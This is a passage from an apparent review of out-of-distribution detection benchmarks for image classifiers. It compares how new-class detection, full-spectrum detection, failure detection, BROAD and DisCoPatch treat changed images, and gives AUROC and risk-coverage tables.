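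Full-spectrum evaluation also has a confound in the opposite direction, because it adds changed images only to the inliers. Suppose a detector ranked every corrupted or restyled image as familiar and scored everything else at random. It would rank 40,000 of the 95,000 inliers correctly and the rest correctly half the time, for an AUROC of 71%, well above MSP's 60.8%. Such a detector is plausible, because detectors on untrained networks scored noisy and restyled images as more familiar than ordinary photographs. Noda and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the appearance of both inliers and outliers.

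Khazaie, Wong and Sabokrou (2022), in *Towards Realistic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, made similar test sets for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 30-class part of ImageNet. They criticised existing tests for favouring methods that assume little variety among inliers, and found that a detector that improves on those tests isn't necessarily more useful under realistic conditions.

### Flagging whatever the classifier gets wrong

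Another view is that a detector should protect users from wrong predictions, whatever causes them. In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao propose that the detector should accept an image x with true class y if the classifier's prediction f(x) equals y, and flag it otherwise. The detector should therefore flag every image of a new class, because the classifier has no correct label for it, and any misclassified image of a familiar class.

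A fixed rule for accepting or flagging changed images works badly. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 36.2% of the restyled images in ImageNet-R, and a ResNet-50 trained with CLIP correctly classified 60.6%. Accepting all the images would therefore let through many errors, and flagging them all would discard many correct answers. With MSP and a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary inliers, the detector accepted 71.6% of the restyled images when it used the ordinary network and 92.3% when it used the CLIP network. A benchmark that expects a detector to flag every restyled image would therefore favour the ordinary network, even though it recognises fewer of them.

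Averly and Chao compared five scores on several classifiers. MSP was always the best at catching misclassified ordinary inliers, and generally the best at separating right from wrong predictions on changed images. No score was consistently best on new classes. In Yang and colleagues' ImageNet-OOD experiments, MSP was also the best at catching classifier mistakes.

They also report that right and wrong predictions on changed images become easier to separate as the classifier's accuracy on those images rises. Their metric may account for part of this. They use the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted images that are classified correctly with the share of correctly classified images that are accepted. F1 rises with accuracy even if the detector accepts every image and so separates nothing. In that case F1 is 2a/(1 + a), where a is the classifier's accuracy, which gives 53% for an accuracy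 of 36.2% and 75% for 60.6%.

#### Measuring silent errors

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, object that many papers aim to catch a classifier's failures but then test whether a detector can recognise a second dataset. A detector even scores better on the usual test for accepting inliers that the classifier gets wrong. They also consider it arbitrary to label changed images as outliers, because nobody has defined how much variation still counts as normal.

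When the correct answer depends on the classifier, a training method that makes the classifier worse can also raise AUROC by adding mistakes that are easy to catch. Jaeger and colleagues instead recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve. This area is the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all thresholds, so improving either the classifier or the detector lowers it.

Suppose a detector ranks five images from most to least trustworthy, and the predictions for them, in order, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The error rates after accepting one, two, three, four and five images are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, which average 19.7%. Swapping the third and fourth images would lower the average to 13%.

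The table gives this average error rate in per cent for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100 (lower is better). The second column of results uses new kinds of object within broader classes that the network was trained to recognise. The last two use new classes, with misclassified inliers removed. The columns contain different shares of failures, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

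| Score | Ordinary inliers | New subclasses | Corrupted images | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 1.4 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 23.8 | 45.6 |
| Max-Logit | 2.4 | 8.6 | 7.9 | 22.6 | 45.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 2.1 | 15.8 | 8.3 | 21.9 | 47.0 |

Max-Logit and Mahalanobis beat MSP on CIFAR-10, but MSP does best wherever the classes or their broader categories are familiar. Across all their datasets, Jaeger and colleagues found no published method that beat softmax baselines over a realistic range of failures.

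They also found that rounding can make MSP look worse than it is. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds many very high probabilities to exactly 1, which erases their order. With a transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised MSP's AUROC for catching mistakes from 85.9% to 94.9%.

### Treating every kind of shift as a target

Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) take the broadest view in *Expecting The Unexpected*. Their benchmark, BROAD, uses ImageNet-1K as the inlier set and tests how well detectors find five kinds of unexpected image: new classes, adversarial images (altered slightly to mislead a classifier), computer-generated images, corrupted images, and photographs that prominently show more than one training class. The corruptions are defocus blur, noise, snow and increased brightness, all at the highest severity.

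They argue that raising an alarm can be easier than giving the right answer, and that many detectors do not change the classifier's accuracy, whereas training for robustness may reduce it. Some users may want to identify generated images even when the classifier labels them correctly. If a photograph shows both a knife and a hat, a system that looks for dangerous objects could label it "hat" and treat it as safe.

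The table gives AUROCs, in per cent, obtained with a vision transformer. The ensemble fits a mixture of Gaussians to eight detectors' scores on ordinary images and flags images whose combination of scores is unusual.

| Detector | New classes | Adversarial | Generated | Corrupted | Several classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.6 | 58.5 | 64.8 | 78.6 | 71.9 |
| Energy | 95.5 | 59.7 | 65.9 | 83.8 | 71.3 |
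| Mahalanobis, last layer | 97.4 | 74.8 | 69.0 | 83.3 | 63.4 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 89.2 | 85.6 | 72.5 | 95.6 | 26.1 |
| Ensemble | 95.0 | 82.7 | 78.5 | 92.8 | 73.3 |

Including early layers helps the Mahalanobis score find corrupted and adversarial images but makes it much worse at finding images that contain several classes. With a ResNet-50, the energy score reached 91.1% on corrupted images but only 73.8% on new classes. Reacting to corruption is a fault in a detector meant to find new classes, but it counts as a success in BROAD.

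The photographs with several classes come from COCO rather than ImageNet, so the difference in source could have affected the result. Guille-Escuret and colleagues checked this with similar COCO photographs that each show only one of the selected classes. Detection of those was close to chance, so the extra objects explain most of the result rather than the source.

BROAD also has an error-detection setting, which compares misclassified changed images with correctly classified ordinary ones. Detectors ranked similarly in both settings, and Guille-Escuret and colleagues suggest that detecting shifts and detecting errors may not conflict. But the two goals do conflict when the classifier labels a corrupted image correctly, and neither setting requires a detector to accept such an image.

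#### A detector built to notice blur

In *DisCoPatch*, Caetano, Viviers and colleagues explicitly count a blurred horse as an outlier, even though horses are familiar. One intended use is industrial inspection, where normal images are plentiful but nobody can list every possible defect in advance.

The method trains a variational autoencoder together with a second network, the discriminator. The autoencoder's reconstructions tend to lack fine detail, while the images it generates from random numbers tend to have the wrong kind of detail. The discriminator learns to distinguish real ImageNet patches from both. At test time, it scores 64 patches from one image, normalises them using only that image's statistics, and averages the scores.

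DisCoPatch reached an AUROC of 97.2% on ImageNet-C in the paper's main comparison (95.5% in its abstract), compared with 84.7% for ASH. This is good evidence that DisCoPatch does what its designers intended. It also reached 95.8% on SSB-hard, where ASH had 74.1%. This is poor evidence that it finds new classes, because the method uses no class labels and its score is far above the 79.2% that a perfect judge of content would get. DisCoPatch is probably detecting differences in how the images were collected or processed.

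Detecting both new classes and changed appearance remains an active goal. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) consider it important in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and test their method on OpenOOD and BROAD.

### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* makes the more fundamental criticism that classifier-based scores measure neither whether an image shows a new class nor whether it comes from a different distribution.

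A classifier's features may not separate its training classes from other inputs. In one experiment, a ResNet-18 was trained to recognise CIFAR-10's aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis score detected dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%.

Even when the features contain the necessary information, a distance score combines it with variation in many irrelevant directions. Using the outliers to choose the best directions improved the Mahalanobis score by over 10 points on average across four ImageNet classifiers. But with one of the transformers, the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so a designer who hasn't seen the outliers can't know which directions to use.

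Scores based on uncertainty have a different problem, since being unsure which label fits isn't the same as facing something new. An ordinary ImageNet photograph may show several objects, so several labels could be reasonable. Uncertainty scores separated such photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Conversely, classifiers were about as confident on the "striped" images in Textures as on inliers, though this example is weaker because the category overlaps with zebras and tigers.

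The paper argues that the usual remedies don't fix this. Ensembles and Bayesian methods estimate how uncertain a model is about its own parameters. That uncertainty shrinks towards zero as the training data grow, even though there are still kinds of object the data don't include. Adding an "other" class helps only if the training examples of "other" resemble the outliers that turn up later. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", detected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.

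A similar objection applies to density models, because a better model of the inliers can be a worse detector. When inliers and outliers follow normal distributions two standard deviations apart, the correct inlier model achieves an AUROC of 86%. A model centred far from the inliers, on the side away from the outliers, achieves 92%.

#### The cost of training on outliers

Outlier exposure might seem to solve the problem by showing the network what to reject. The paper tests it on CIFAR-10 with the loss

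L = E_inlier[ℓ(f(x), y)] + α · E_outlier[ℓ(f(x′), u)]

Here ℓ is the usual classification loss, u gives every class the same probability, and α is 0.5. The training outliers came from 597 ImageNet classes chosen to avoid the CIFAR classes. A ResNet-18 trained this way detected most of the new-class sets better than one with ordinary training, though not MNIST. But its accuracy fell by over 10% on familiar classes with a changed appearance, using test images from STL-10, CINIC-10 and a corrupted version of CIFAR-10.

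The choice of datasets may have contributed to this result. STL-10 and most of CINIC-10 come from ImageNet, like the training outliers, so the network may have learned to assign low confidence to ImageNet photographs in general. That can't explain the loss of accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. In theory, this kind of training doesn't have to reduce accuracy. The ideal network makes the class probabilities more equal without changing which is highest, so a drop in accuracy means real training departs from that ideal.

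#### How far the argument reaches

The paper concludes that researchers must choose between generalising to changed images and detecting them. It favours generalising when the change is mild, such as noise or a different hospital's scanner. Convolutional networks and data augmentation are designed to keep predictions stable when appearance changes, so using those predictions to detect the changes works against the design.

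The experiments show that classifier-based scores can't be relied on to find new classes, though their results on matched classes are often well above chance. The argument against them is also weaker if the goal is to catch mistakes. On familiar classes, uncertainty about the label is close to the right thing to measure, which would explain why MSP does so well there, but confident mistakes on new classes remain a problem.

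### One blurred dog

The goals give conflicting instructions for a heavily blurred photograph of a dog, shown to a classifier that knows dogs.

| Goal | Classifier says "dog" | Classifier says "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Finding new classes (Ahmed and Courville) | Accept | Accept |
| Full-spectrum detection (Zhang and colleagues) | Accept | Accept |
| Failure detection (Averly and Chao; Jaeger and colleagues) | Accept | Flag |
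| BROAD, shift detection | Flag | Flag |
| BROAD, error detection | Not tested | Flag |
| DisCoPatch | Flag | Flag |

The "wrong questions" paper doesn't fit neatly into the table because it sets no rule for single images. It implies that, for a mildly blurred photo of a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is better than a detector that flags the image.

Suppose the classifier gets 60 out of 100 such photographs right. A detector that flags all 100 makes no mistakes by BROAD's shift-detection standard, 60 by the failure-detection standard and 100 by the full-spectrum standard. Accepting the 40 misclassified dogs is correct for new-class detection but could still be dangerous in practice, so a system built to detect new classes needs another safeguard against ordinary errors. For example, it could report poor image quality separately from an unfamiliar object.

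### Which benchmarks suit which goal

A benchmark for new-class detection must use inliers and outliers with the same range of appearances, which rules out ordinary cross-dataset pairs. Held-out classes from one source come closest, especially when the test is repeated with several different splits of the classes into inliers and outliers. Applying the same corruptions and styles to both groups then tests whether the detector ignores them.

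Failure detection permits a wider mix of images. A detector can legitimately use appearance if it helps to predict mistakes, and images from a second dataset count as valid failures if none of them shows a training class. But the mix should resemble the images the classifier will be used on, including ordinary and mildly changed images that it classifies correctly. A test dominated by house numbers would be a poor guide to failure detection for a classifier used mostly on slightly blurred photographs.

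For broad detection, the clearest test of sensitivity to appearance compares the same images before and after a change. Each kind of shift also needs its own score, because a cross-dataset pair can't show whether a detector responded to class or appearance. Benchmark designers must also decide how much blur counts as abnormal. BROAD avoids that decision by using only the highest severity.

Easy cross-dataset pairs are still useful as a minimum test. A CIFAR-10 classifier can't label a house number correctly, so a detector should flag it under every goal in the table. Only a failure on such a pair is informative. GradNorm reached 90.3% on ImageNet-1K's far outliers but only 57.6% on CIFAR-10's. Ahmed and Courville accept that these pairs may have some value as "very preliminary reliability certification" and for diagnosing odd behaviour in density models, such as assigning high likelihoods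 to SVHN images.

Even a minimum test needs images free of low-level artefacts. Zhang and colleagues exclude the old resized versions of LSUN and Tiny-ImageNet because the artefacts in those images make detection trivial.
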